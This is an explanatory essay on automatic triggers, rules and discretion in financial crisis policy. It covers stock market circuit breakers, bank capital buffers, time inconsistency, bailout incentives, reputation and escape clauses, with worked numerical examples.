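# Automatic Triggers and Discretion in Financial Crisis Policy

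## Rules, triggers and discretion in a crisis

When the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, the US stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes. The exchanges wrote this rule years ago, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, approved it. The index fell that far on four days in March 2020, and trading stopped each time. Regulators can also make the largest American banks hold extra capital, a cushion against losses, when risks are building up in the financial system, but only if officials vote for it. In December 2020, the Federal Reserve Board (2020), which governs the US central bank, announced that it had voted to leave this extra requirement at zero.

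Governments preparing for a financial crisis can decide beforehand that a measured event will set off a fixed response, leave the decision to officials when the time comes, or choose something in between. Economists call this choice "rules versus discretion". In *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*, Plosser (2016), a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, traces the debate back at least to a 1936 article on monetary policy by Henry Simons.

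### From rules to discretion

A rule is a policy whose makers state in advance what they will do in each specified circumstance. It need not be rigid. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, use the example of government relief for flood victims. One rule could be that the government never pays, and another that it pays each victim 10% of what the damaged property was worth before the flood. Under the 10% rule, the government responds to floods, but everyone knows the terms before a flood happens.

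A trigger is narrower than a rule. It is a measured condition that, once met, sets off a response fixed in advance. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. Many rules have no trigger. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate whatever happened in the economy. The formula that the economist John Taylor proposed for central banks moves the interest rate a little with every small change in inflation or output. With a trigger, nothing happens until the indicator reaches the threshold, and then the whole response starts at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, uses the word in this sense in *Economic Downturns* (2025) for benefit programmes that expand when the unemployment rate reaches a set level.

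Discretion is the freedom to choose the policy that looks best at the time of decision. Under Plosser's definition, officials with discretion are not bound by their earlier actions or plans. VoxEU's *Rules vs discretion in macroprudential policies*, an article on bank regulation, similarly describes discretion as a "purely case-by-case assessment by public authorities". The flood example shows its appeal. If a river that almost never floods sweeps away the homes of people who had no reason to expect it, they get nothing under a rule of no relief, but an official with discretion can help them.

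Under guided discretion, officials start from the setting a formula recommends but may overrule it. European bank regulators work this way. They call the formula a buffer guide, which the European Systemic Risk Board's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2017* (2018) defines as a link between the level of an indicator and the level of extra capital. *Shelter from the storm* (Babić and Fahr, 2019) describes how officials then weigh other data and apply their own judgement. In 2018, the formula pointed to an extra capital requirement of 0.75% for Slovakia, but the Slovak central bank chose 1.5%.

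These arrangements differ in how much they leave to be decided once trouble arrives. The stock market halt leaves very little. A trigger that a named official may suspend leaves one decision open. Plosser proposed a looser scheme for the Federal Reserve, in which its policymakers would publish the interest rates that several formulas recommend and could depart from them if they publicly explained why. International guidance on extra bank capital is looser still. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), national authorities must all calculate one common indicator, but it "does not need to play a dominant role" in their decisions. The Federal Reserve Board's policy statement, *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2016), leaves the Board almost full discretion. It lists the kinds of evidence the Board would consult, commits to no fixed set of indicators,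 and says the Board expects to consider the matter at least once a year.

Neither end of the range is completely pure. Legislators can repeal a law, and Plosser thinks that full commitment is impossible in a democracy, although repeal can be difficult. An "automatic" response may also need people to carry it out. The New York Stock Exchange called the market halt an "automatic mechanism" in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). The filing also says that staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, stop trading by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took them about a minute in March 2020, and they had no say in whether trading should stop.

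### What a crisis does to banks and incomes

Most instruments in this field deal with either banks losing money or households losing income, so a few basic ideas come up repeatedly.

Bank capital is the owners' stake in a bank, equal to the value of everything the bank owns minus everything it owes. It is a source of funding that the bank never has to repay, not cash in a vault. A bank with $100 million of loans and other assets that owes $92 million to depositors and other lenders has $8 million of capital, or 8% of its assets. If borrowers default on $5 million of loans, the bank still owes $92 million, so the whole loss comes out of the owners' stake, which drops to $3 million, or about 3.2% of the remaining assets. If the bank then loses more than another $3 million, it is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns.

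Regulators require banks to keep capital above a minimum percentage of their assets, usually after weighting each asset by its riskiness. A bank that has taken losses can get back above the minimum by selling new shares, which is hard in a crisis, or by reducing its assets. If the bank in the example had to hold capital equal to 8% of its unweighted assets, its remaining $3 million would support only $37.5 million of assets, and it would have to shed more than half of its loans. When many banks cut back together, sound businesses lose credit too. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, wants banks to build up extra capital in good times so that they can absorb losses in bad times and keep lending.

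Depositors can cause trouble more quickly. They can usually ask for their money at any time, while the bank's own borrowers repay over years, so no ordinary bank could pay all its depositors on one day. A bank run begins when depositors hurry to withdraw because they expect others to do so. The bank then has to sell assets fast, often at poor prices, and the losses reduce its capital, which can ruin a bank that was solvent when the run began.

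A recession is a broad fall in output, employment and income that lasts more than a few months. Bank trouble can cause a recession because firms that cannot borrow cut jobs. Recessions can also lead to bank trouble, as people who lose their jobs stop repaying loans. Governments often respond with fiscal stimulus, which is higher public spending or tax cuts to support demand. Some of this support, known as automatic stabilizers, needs no new law. When incomes fall, more people qualify for unemployment insurance and food assistance, and people owe less tax. Further stimulus needs a new law unless an earlier one contains a trigger for it.

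The last of these ideas is moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risks when they expect others to bear their losses. In Buol and Vaughan's flood example, people build houses on a floodplain despite official warnings because they have seen the government compensate earlier victims. Similarly, bankers who believe that supervisors will let a weak bank stay open have less reason to keep their bank's capital high. Because people act on what they expect officials to do, the choice between a rule and discretion can change their behavior long before a crisis.

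### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a response, a condition for switching off, and a provision on who may override it. Different people often control these parts.

Somebody has to produce the indicator. A private company calculates the S&P 500 from share prices. Government statisticians estimate the unemployment rate from surveys. A bank's capital ratio comes from the bank's own accounts, which supervisors examine, so the firm that the trigger is meant to restrain helps measure it. An indicator can also become unavailable when people need it. After the trading halts of March 2020, a task force of exchanges, regulators and securities firms recommended a backup for the S&P 500.

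Whoever writes the rule normally sets the threshold and the response. The exchanges do this for the market halt, with the SEC's approval, and Congress does it for federal benefits. A threshold can stay fixed or move. The exchanges define theirs as a percentage and convert it into index points each day, using the previous close. Others, such as benefit offices or bank supervisors, usually carry out the response, and they may have had no part in designing the rule.

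Drafters can make a crisis response end after a fixed time, when an indicator crosses a threshold, or when officials decide to end it. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a US government guide for investors, the trading halt triggered by a 7% fall lasts 15 minutes, even if traders are still frightened. Emergency benefits can end when unemployment drops back past a threshold. Extra capital requirements for banks stay in force until officials remove them, but under the US Federal Reserve Board's regulation, the requirement returns to zero after 12 months unless the Board acts to keep or change it.

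The power to override a trigger can mean stopping a response it has set off or acting when it has not fired. This power may belong to the officials who run the programme, to another body whose agreement they need, or only to the legislature. An official who can cancel the response alone and without giving reasons has something close to discretion, whatever the law calls it, while one who needs a new act of Congress has very little.

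The table shows these parts for four instruments. The countercyclical capital buffer is the extra bank capital from the opening example. Its common indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between the ratio of private credit to national income and that ratio's long-run trend. In the United States, a 1991 law introduced mandatory action against weak banks. Before that, according to Buol and Vaughan, supervisors had almost complete discretion over closing banks. Since then, they have had to take certain steps once a bank's capital ratio falls below set thresholds.

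| Instrument | Indicator | Response | Who can override | Is the switch-off automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market circuit breaker (US) | One-day fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Nobody in the ordinary course; changing the rule takes SEC approval | Yes, by the clock |
| Automatic stabilizers | Household income and employment; for emergency benefits, a statistic such as the unemployment rate | Benefit payments rise and tax bills fall | The legislature, by passing a law | Yes, as incomes or the statistic recover |
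| Countercyclical capital buffer | Credit-to-GDP gap, with other measures that officials choose | Banks must hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | The national authority, which sets the requirement itself | Generally no; in the US it lapses after 12 months unless the Board acts |
| Mandatory action against weak banks (US) | The bank's capital ratio | Supervisors must restrict the bank and, at very low capital, normally close it | Supervisors, within limits in the law | Restrictions generally end when the ratio recovers; a closure is final |

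Unlike the other tools, the buffer has no threshold that obliges anyone to act. Officials must vote to raise it even when the indicator is high. RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reports that the Czech central bank's board voted in June 2026 to raise the buffer by a quarter of a percentage point.

### False alarms, missed crises and unused responses

A trigger can fire when no action is needed, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when action is needed, which is a missed crisis. For any given indicator, moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. If Congress extended unemployment benefits after a very small rise in joblessness, it would sometimes pay for extensions during a brief downturn. If it waited for a very large rise, many people would run out of benefits before the extension began.

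The harm each error does depends on the response. A needless 15-minute pause in trading inconveniences people who wanted to trade. Closing a sound bank by mistake wipes out its owners and is hard to undo. A trigger with a drastic response therefore needs stronger evidence behind it, or a person with the power to stop it. Officials with discretion also raise false alarms and miss crises, but their errors are harder to show afterwards because they never announced what would make them act.

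Some false alarms occur because the ratio of credit to income rises when income falls. Suppose private credit in a country is 150 and national income is 100, so the ratio is 150%. If income falls to 95 and credit stays at 150, the ratio rises to about 158%. This looks like a credit boom, but the country is in a slump. The Basel Committee warns authorities against following the measure in such a case.

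Governments can also prepare a response and then fail to use it, sometimes because nobody is sure that the condition for using it has been met. GAO notes that it is hard to assess the economy accurately in real time, and the committee of economists that dates American recessions usually announces their start many months late. Babić and Fahr point out that the credit figures European authorities use to set bank capital requirements are typically two quarters old.

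At other times officials see the problem but would rather not act. A supervisor who closes a bank immediately faces the costs of liquidating it, while one who waits can hope that it will recover. Economists use the term forbearance when a supervisor chooses not to act against a bank weak enough to justify action. The more general term is inaction bias, officials' tendency to delay a measure whose drawbacks are immediate and whose benefits are uncertain and come later. Babić and Fahr observe that an authority may also look foolish if it raises capital requirements based on data that statisticians later revise, and that announcing a build-up of risk could itself alarm markets.

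Doubt and reluctance are hard to separate in practice, because an official who does not want to act can usually find a reason to wait for better data. A trigger gets around the reluctance only when its condition leaves little to argue about, such as a 7% fall in an index. If the condition is "severe distress in the financial system", somebody has to declare the distress, and a reluctant official can put that off too.

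## Time inconsistency: why governments abandon their own best plans

Poor data and reluctance to act can stop officials from carrying out a sensible plan. Even officials who had perfect data and were willing to act would face another problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time inconsistent if it is the best one when the government makes it, but the government will later want to abandon it even if nothing unforeseen happens.

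Milton Friedman had argued that governments should follow rules because officials know too little about when and how strongly their policies work. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that even a government that knew all this and wanted only the best for its citizens could do better by giving up its discretion. The argument helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

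### Houses on the flood plain

Suppose a country is best off if nobody builds on a certain flood plain. If people build there anyway, the best option is to protect their houses with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will never build these defenses. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never face the choice. But people can see that once enough houses are there, the government will prefer to protect them. So people build houses, the army engineers build levees, and the country pays to protect houses it would rather not have had.

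The example depends on three premises. The government tries to maximize some agreed measure of society's welfare. People have some idea of what it will do, though they need not predict it perfectly. Their expectations affect what they do now, because they choose where to build before the government decides whether to build levees.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds the condition that private choices must affect other people. If each family paid for its own levee, the government would have no reason to care where it lived. She also points out that people's interests in such examples are less aligned than they seem. The families may be identical, but each cares about its own house, while everyone shares the bill for protecting it.

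A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period model shows where the change of mind comes from. Let *x* be the number of houses, *g* the protection that the government supplies later, and *W*(*x*, *g*) society's welfare. When the government plans ahead, it knows that people will build more if they expect more protection, so its best *g* satisfies

∂W/∂g + (∂W/∂x)(dx/dg) = 0.

The second term is the harm done by the extra houses that the promise of protection attracts. Once the houses are built, *x* is fixed and this term disappears. The government then chooses *g* so that ∂W/∂g = 0, which means more protection than it planned. The planned and chosen levels of protection agree only if expected protection does not affect building, or if building does not affect welfare.

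Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may copy it freely, but inventors who expected free copying would invent less. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment because they expected price controls later.

### Surprise inflation

The best-known example is inflation. Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, real wages fall and firms hire more people. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983) note in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each 1% of surprise inflation saved the government about $10 billion.

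A simple form of their model gives society's loss in a given year as

½π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, both in percent. The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of a surprise, and *b* measures how much each percentage point of surprise is worth. A lower loss is better, and a negative loss is a gain.

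Let *b* be 4. The central bank chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. An extra point of inflation adds π to the loss and brings a benefit of 4, so the central bank raises inflation until π reaches 4, whatever people expected. The table gives the loss in each case.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank delivers 0% | 0 | 16 |
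| Central bank delivers 4% | −8 | 8 |

When the central bank promises zero inflation and people believe it, the loss is 0 if the bank keeps its word and −8 if it doesn't. The lower loss tempts even a well-meaning bank to break its promise. In Barro and Gordon's account, taxes and unemployment benefits leave employment lower than society would like, so citizens themselves would welcome the boost to employment.

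People who understand this will not believe the promise, so they expect 4% inflation, and wages rise accordingly. The central bank could still deliver zero, but inflation would then be lower than employers and workers had allowed for, and the resulting slump would bring the loss to 16. It delivers 4% instead, and the loss is 8. Because people expected this inflation, it harms everyone without raising employment above what it would have been with stable prices. If the central bank had been unable to break its promise, the loss would have been 0.

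### Why banks expect a rescue

Bank rescues follow the same logic, as a two-stage example shows. In the first stage, a bank chooses between safe loans, which earn its owners $5 million for certain, and risky ones. The risky loans earn $10 million three times in four and go bad one time in four, leaving the bank unable to survive without help. In the second stage, the government decides whether to help. If it lets the bank fail, the owners lose $20 million, and depositors, borrowers and other banks suffer $100 million of damage. If it rescues the bank, the owners lose nothing and taxpayers pay $30 million.

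Once the bank is in trouble, a rescue costs $30 million and a failure costs $100 million, so a government that cares about the public rescues it. The owners can predict this when they choose how to lend. If they expect a rescue, risky loans earn them $7.5 million on average (three quarters of $10 million), which is more than the $5 million from safe lending. If they expect no rescue, they must also count a one-in-four chance of losing $20 million, which lowers the average to $2.5 million, so they lend safely. A government that could bind itself never to rescue the bank would therefore never face the choice between rescue and failure.

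Taxpayers pay $7.5 million on average for these rescues, while the owners gain only $2.5 million from the extra risk, so the country is $5 million worse off. Unlike in the inflation case, somebody gains, which gives bankers a reason to oppose a binding rule. But the promise need not be perfectly credible, because with these numbers the owners take the risk only if they think the chance of a rescue is more than one half.

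Writers have worried about rescuing individual banks at least since Walter Bagehot in 1873. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, studied what happens when the government can help only by helping everyone. A central bank that cuts interest rates in a crisis makes borrowing cheaper for weak banks, but also for firms with worthless projects. Much of the harm from cheaper borrowing for those firms is the same whether few banks or many need help.

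Suppose there are ten banks like the one above, and a rate cut costs $300 million however many it saves. The central bank will let one troubled bank fail, because that costs only $100 million, but if all ten are in trouble at once, it will cut rates to avoid $1 billion of damage. A banker whose rivals all lend safely should therefore lend safely too. But if the rivals have all made risky loans that would go bad at the same time, "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," as Farhi and Tirole put it, because a rescue will come.

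In Farhi and Tirole's full model, banks choose how much short-term debt to take on. More debt lets them grow but leaves them short of cash in a crisis. If the central bank can commit to a policy in advance, it keeps interest rates at their normal level even in a crisis, and the banks hold enough cash to get through. Without commitment, this outcome is still possible, but so are worse ones in which banks hold too little cash and the central bank bails them out. When the banks can also choose which risks to take, they all choose risks that would make them fail at the same time. Standard finance theory predicts the reverse, because an investment that pays off when others are failing is especially valuable.

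In the model, the remedy is for regulators to make every bank hold enough cash before a crisis to continue at normal interest rates. The central bank then gains nothing by cutting rates. Breaking up large banks does not help, because ten small banks can together take the same risks as one big one. This result assumes that a large bank's failure is no worse than the failure of several small ones of the same total size, and Farhi and Tirole acknowledge that it would change if the large failure did more harm.

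Deposit freezes, a standard defense against bank runs, have a similar weakness. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, of whom 25 urgently need their money. The authorities announce that the bank will pay the first 25 people who ask and then stop until its loans come due. If the other 75 believe this, they have no reason to hurry, because the bank will keep enough to pay them later. Ennis and Keister explain in *Banking Panics and Policy Responses* that waiting is then best for each of them, whatever the others do. No run starts, so the authorities never have to impose the freeze.

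Now suppose that all 100 depositors run anyway. The first 25 in the queue are a random mix, so only about six of them are likely to need money urgently. About 19 people who need money for rent or medicine are still waiting when the freeze begins. Officials who care about them will want to keep paying, even though this drains the bank further. For this reason, Ennis and Keister (2007) found in *Bank Runs and Institutions* that a complete freeze is typically not the best response once a run is under way. In their model, authorities that cannot commit in advance suspend payments only partially, which is sometimes too little to prevent a run. Nearly every depositor may then take part.

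### Learning, weakness of will and rivalry

Governments also drop plans because they have learned something, and they may be right to. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for this, since a plan can state in advance what to do in each circumstance. One test of an exception is whether the government would have allowed it if it had thought of the event beforehand. A government with a policy of building no levees would probably have wanted an exception for an old town that everyone thought safe until engineers discovered that a river threatened it. It would not have wanted one for people who built on a known flood plain because they expected levees, since it foresaw that case and meant the policy to deter them.

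Outsiders find the test hard to apply, because officials who want to escape a promise can claim that circumstances have changed. The same problem arises when AI companies revise their safety pledges.

Time inconsistency also differs from weakness of will. A smoker who plans to quit tomorrow and then lights a cigarette has given in to an immediate desire. Kydland and Prescott's officials, however, take the whole future into account, and their aims never change. Instead, the constraints they face change from one date to the next, according to a description of the 2004 prize quoted in UC Davis' lecture slides, *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*. In the flood plain example, the new constraint is that the houses have already been built.

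People often illustrate time inconsistency with Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. But his case is closer to the smoker's, because the song changes what he wants. Binding oneself in advance would work against either problem, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

Rivalry between governments is also different from time inconsistency. Suppose two countries compete to attract banks. Both would prefer high capital requirements everywhere, but each lowers its own to draw business from the other, though neither has changed its mind. If only one binds itself to high requirements, it loses its banks, so they need an agreement that covers both. A government with a time inconsistency problem can solve it alone if it can find a way to bind itself.

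The two problems can occur together. In Farhi and Tirole's model, bankers gamble because their rivals do, but this apparent problem among banks arises only because they expect a bailout. The central bank could end it by committing not to provide one.

### Do the premises hold?

Kydland and Prescott say their argument requires only that policy be partly predictable. Few people study the army engineers' incentives before choosing a house, but the government's past behavior is often enough of a guide, as it was for the builders in Buol and Vaughan's flood example.

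Officials may also take time to learn how people respond. Kydland and Prescott simulated this with a tax credit for business investment. The simulated government estimated how firms invest and chose the best credit on that basis. Firms then changed their behavior, so the government estimated and chose again. In one run, the economy did better for two rounds, got worse after the third, and settled in a state clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round. The simulations used invented economies with assumed numbers, so they show that this can happen but not that it is common.

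US inflation history gives some support to the idea that expectations follow policy. *Time Consistency*, a 2018 primer on the economics blog Money and Banking, reports that inflation averaged 5.2% a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0% from 1990 on. In the 1970s, people expected higher inflation whenever oil prices jumped. After 1990 they hardly reacted, which *Time Consistency* attributes to the Federal Reserve's steadier approach. But much else changed over those decades, and the Federal Reserve was not following a binding rule in the later period.

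Kydland and Prescott accept that choosing the best policy at each moment would work well if people formed their expectations mechanically from past prices instead of looking ahead. Their argument should therefore be strongest for large banks, which have much at stake and can pay specialists to predict what regulators will do. It is probably weaker for households deciding how much to save in case they lose their jobs.

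The premise that governments mean well can also be criticized as too generous. Stokey thinks that many of the biggest policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from interest groups and have little to do with time inconsistency, which gives her a separate reason to favor rules. In one of her models, far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random, and a simple rule is worthwhile if the short-sighted kind is likely enough, because it restrains short-sighted governments a great deal and far-sighted ones only a little. But a bad government may write the rule, and its successors will then find the rule hard to change.

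Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, made a more direct challenge. He wrote in his 1998 book *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* that he had never felt or witnessed the temptation to create surprise inflation. In Barro and Gordon's formula, an official without this temptation behaves as if *b* were zero. The loss is then just ½π², so zero inflation is best both before and after people form their expectations, and no rule is necessary.

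Blinder's testimony is good evidence about the Federal Reserve of his time. It is weaker evidence about central banks in general, because by then many governments had chosen their central bankers and designed their institutions partly to prevent the temptation. It also does not apply to bank rescues, which officials usually justify openly by saying that failure would be worse, the same motive as in the example above.

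### Reputation instead of a rule

A policymaker with discretion may still keep a promise so that people believe the next one. Barro and Gordon worked out how much restraint this incentive can produce. Suppose that if the central bank breaks its promise of zero inflation, people expect 4% the following year and then trust it again. Breaking the promise lowers the bank's loss this year from 0 to −8, a gain of 8, but next year the bank suffers a loss of 8 that it could have avoided.

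Let *q* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the bank gives to next year's losses compared with this year's. The punishment is then worth 8*q*, which is less than 8, so the bank breaks its promise. People can anticipate this, so a promise of zero inflation fails.

A less ambitious promise can succeed. With *b* at 4, the lowest inflation rate that the bank would actually stick to is

4(1 − q)/(1 + q).

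If *q* is 0.9, the rate is about 0.2% and the yearly loss is 0.02, almost as low as under a binding rule. If the bank cares half as much about next year as about this one, the rate is 1.3% and the loss is about 0.9. Both losses are far below the 8 that results when reputation plays no part.

The result depends on how long people stay suspicious. If they distrusted the bank for two years and *q* were 0.9, the punishment would be worth 13.7, and the bank would keep a promise of zero inflation. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust lasts. Barro (1986), in *Reputation and monetary policy*, lists this lack of a unique answer as one shortcoming of the approach. The other is that the approach works only if the future has no known end. A policymaker in the last period has no reason to protect a reputation and will cheat. People know this, so good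 behavior in the period before earns nothing, and the policymaker will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

Reputation is also weakest when a government most needs it. Barro and Gordon expect the benefit of surprise inflation to be high in recessions and wars. Suppose that *b* doubles to 8 for one year. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation rises from 8 to 32, but the later punishment is no larger. Reputation may be even less effective at deterring bank rescues. The officials who approve a rescue get credit for ending the crisis, but the extra risk it encourages can take years to cause losses, and many of those officials will have left office by then.

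Reputation works only if the public can tell whether the policymaker kept the promise. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate, which anyone can check, with one that promises a certain rate of money growth, which people in her model can only infer from inflation. In the second case, inflation sometimes rises by bad luck and the public punishes a bank that did nothing wrong. A central bank that cannot commit itself may therefore prefer to fix the exchange rate, even if doing so controls inflation less closely. Kydland and Prescott similarly want rules to be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. The public can also check more easily whether a policymaker followed a published threshold than whether it kept a promise to act "when necessary".

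### What makes a rule binding

Announcing a rule does not solve the problem, because the announcement is itself a promise. The blog Money and Banking explains that officials can be expected to break an earlier commitment if they have the means and a motive. A law against bailouts leaves both in place. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have banned bailouts, but the blog expects that Congress would repeal such a ban in a severe crisis. It cites 2008, when Congress quickly created a new rescue fund.

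Some proposals would take away governments' ability to abandon their plans. Buol and Vaughan mention a constitutional amendment prohibiting flood relief. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could set tax, spending and monetary rules by law, with any change taking effect only after two years. By then, the reason for a surprise policy change would usually have passed.

Other measures would reduce the motive. The government could prohibit building on the flood plain, so that there are no houses to protect. Farhi and Tirole's cash requirement for banks works this way, as do the high capital requirements and automatic recapitalization of failing banks that Money and Banking recommends. In the two-stage example, if better preparation cut the damage from a failure from $100 million to $20 million, the government would no longer want to spend $30 million on a rescue, and its promise to let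 the bank fail would be believable without any law. These measures have to be in force before the trouble starts, and governments can relax them too in good years.

Kydland and Prescott would make their rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations". This is a modest exception for ordinary monetary policy, but a rule for financial crises applies mainly in emergencies, so the exception could cover most of the cases the rule is meant for. Whether the drafters of such a rule include a suspension clause or delegate the decision to an independent body, they have to decide who may declare an emergency and what negative consequences the declaration will have.

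## Escape clauses: rules that can be suspended

A government that binds itself completely to a rule cannot give in to temptation, but it also cannot respond to events that the rule's drafters did not foresee. Although drafters could in principle specify the right response to every possible event, in practice they miss some, and their successors then have to follow instructions that fit a different problem.

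An escape clause lets officials suspend a rule under stated conditions or if they accept a stated penalty. Economists have proposed other compromises between strict rules and discretion, such as choosing the right official or using the rule only as a benchmark.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

When a jump in oil prices threatens jobs, a central bank can save some of them by letting prices rise faster for a while, unless a rule forces it to keep inflation at zero. With full discretion, though, it is tempted to create surprise inflation even in calm years.

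Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to inflate, so people expect less inflation. But after a large shock, the banker lets employment swing more than society would like. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

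The earlier inflation example, with two changes, can illustrate this. The loss from missing the employment target now grows with the square of the miss, and each year a shock of size 4 pushes employment up or down with equal probability. The central bank can soften the shock only by letting inflation move. The table gives society's average yearly loss, omitting a part that is the same in every row.

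| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker who shares society's preferences | 4% | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Banker who cares 3 times as much about inflation | 1.3% | 0.9 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Banker who cares 10 times as much | 0.4% | 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Strict rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With these numbers, the best banker cares a little over three times as much about inflation as society does, but average inflation is still above 1%. Yuan, Miller and Chen (2006) point out in *The Making of Optimal and Consistent Policy* that such a banker cannot remove the excess inflation entirely.

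Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* describes a better arrangement, in which society appoints a banker with ordinary preferences but sets an inflation target below the rate it wants. In the example, the banker would aim for −4%, give in to the usual temptation, and deliver zero inflation on average, which would reduce the total loss to 4. The full result holds only if one year's unemployment does not carry over into the next. The government would also have to keep assigning a target that everyone knows it does not want the bank to hit.

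### How much an override should cost

A central banker who suits ordinary years may be the wrong person for a catastrophe. In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed that the government appoint a conservative central banker but keep the power to overrule that person if it accepted a fixed penalty, such as the political damage from a public dismissal.

A simple sketch shows why the size of the cost matters. If officials follow the rule when a shock of size *s* hits, the unanswered shock costs society ½s². If they override the rule, they can deal with the shock fully but must pay *c*. They should override only when ½s² is greater than *c*, which means when

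|s| > √(2c).

If *c* is 8, they override the rule only for shocks larger than 4. A shock of 3 would cause a loss of 4.5 under the rule, so they keep to it. A shock of 6 would cause a loss of 18, so they override the rule and lose 8 instead.

Suppose shocks follow a bell curve on which about two thirds are smaller than 2. With *c* at 8, officials override the rule in about one year in 22. If *c* were 0.5, they would override it in about six years out of ten, and the public would have little reason to believe in it. If *c* were 50, they would almost never override it, accepting even a shock of 9 and the resulting loss of 40.5.

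The sketch leaves out the central bank's temptation to break its promise in calm years. In the earlier example, breaking a promise of zero inflation was worth 8 to the bank even without a shock. A penalty of less than 8 for overriding the rule would not restrain that bank, so *c* has to be higher than the sketch suggests.

Lohmann's model also differs in that the banker responds to ordinary shocks, though less than the government would like. In an extreme shock, the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from stepping in. The power to override therefore changes policy even if the government never uses it. People who set wages take this into account, so the government has to consider their expectations when it chooses the banker and the cost of overriding.

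### The Taylor rule as a benchmark

Officials can also use a rule as a benchmark without promising to follow it. John Taylor's 1993 formula sets the central bank's interest rate, in percent, at

2 + π + ½(π − 2) + ½y,

where π is inflation and *y* is the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level. If inflation is 2% and output is at that level, the formula gives 4%. If inflation rises to 4% and output is 1% too high, it gives 7.5%. The interest rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms.

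Plosser proposes that the Federal Reserve publish figures from policy formulas and explain its departures from them. Officials who overrode a formula would then be embarrassed if their explanation was weak. Plosser notes that the Fed's staff already calculate several formulas for its policymakers. Simple formulas also work well in many models of the economy, so officials need not agree on one model before using them.

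However, Plosser accepts that the formulas sometimes give widely different rates, and an official could then cite whichever one supports a decision already made. In a deep slump, Taylor's formula can also give a rate that is hard to deliver, such as −1.5% when inflation is 1% and output is 8% below potential.

### When officials know more than the public

Officials often know things that outsiders cannot check, such as how close a bank is to collapse. If outsiders could check them easily, a rule could state the right response to each case. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (*Commitment vs. Flexibility*, 2003) asked how much freedom to give a decision-maker who has such private information but is biased toward spending now. Their main model describes a person tempted to save too little, but they apply the same mathematics to governments that spend too much.

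In a simple version, a country's true need for public spending can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Only the government knows the need, and it always wants to spend 25% more than that. If the need is 60, it asks for 75, and nobody can tell this from an honest request for 75. But a request for 110 cannot be honest, because the need is never above 100, so a limit that rules out such requests does no harm.

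The best limit is lower still. A limit of *L* restrains governments whose true need is above 0.8*L*, and it should equal the average need in those cases:

(0.8L + 100)/2 = L.

This gives a limit of about 83. Governments with needs below 67 spend as much as they want, which is a little more than they need. The others spend 83, which is too much for some and too little for others. If governments wanted twice what they needed, the best limit would drop to 67.

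Amador and colleagues prove that when needs have an upper bound, the best arrangement always includes a hard limit. If the distribution of needs meets a certain condition, as many common distributions do, a hard limit alone is best. Otherwise, also forbidding some intermediate amounts can help by leading some governments to choose a smaller amount.

The upper bound matters for crises because nobody knows how bad the worst one could be. Suppose that, for any level of need, the years that exceed it have an average need 1.5 times that level. A government whose need is exactly at that level, and who exaggerates it by 25%, asks for 1.25 times the level, which is less than this average. Any limit would then cut useful spending by more than it saved in waste, so the best policy is to have no limit. The case for a hard limit is therefore stronger for ordinary budgets than for financial panics.

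The choice also changes if somebody can verify the government's claim at a cost. A limit with an escape clause can then be tight in ordinary years and be suspended in extreme ones after a review. The clause is worthwhile if extreme needs are common enough, the bias is strong and the review costs little. Switzerland's government, for example, can depart from its budget rule in a natural disaster or severe recession, but only if a supermajority of legislators agrees.

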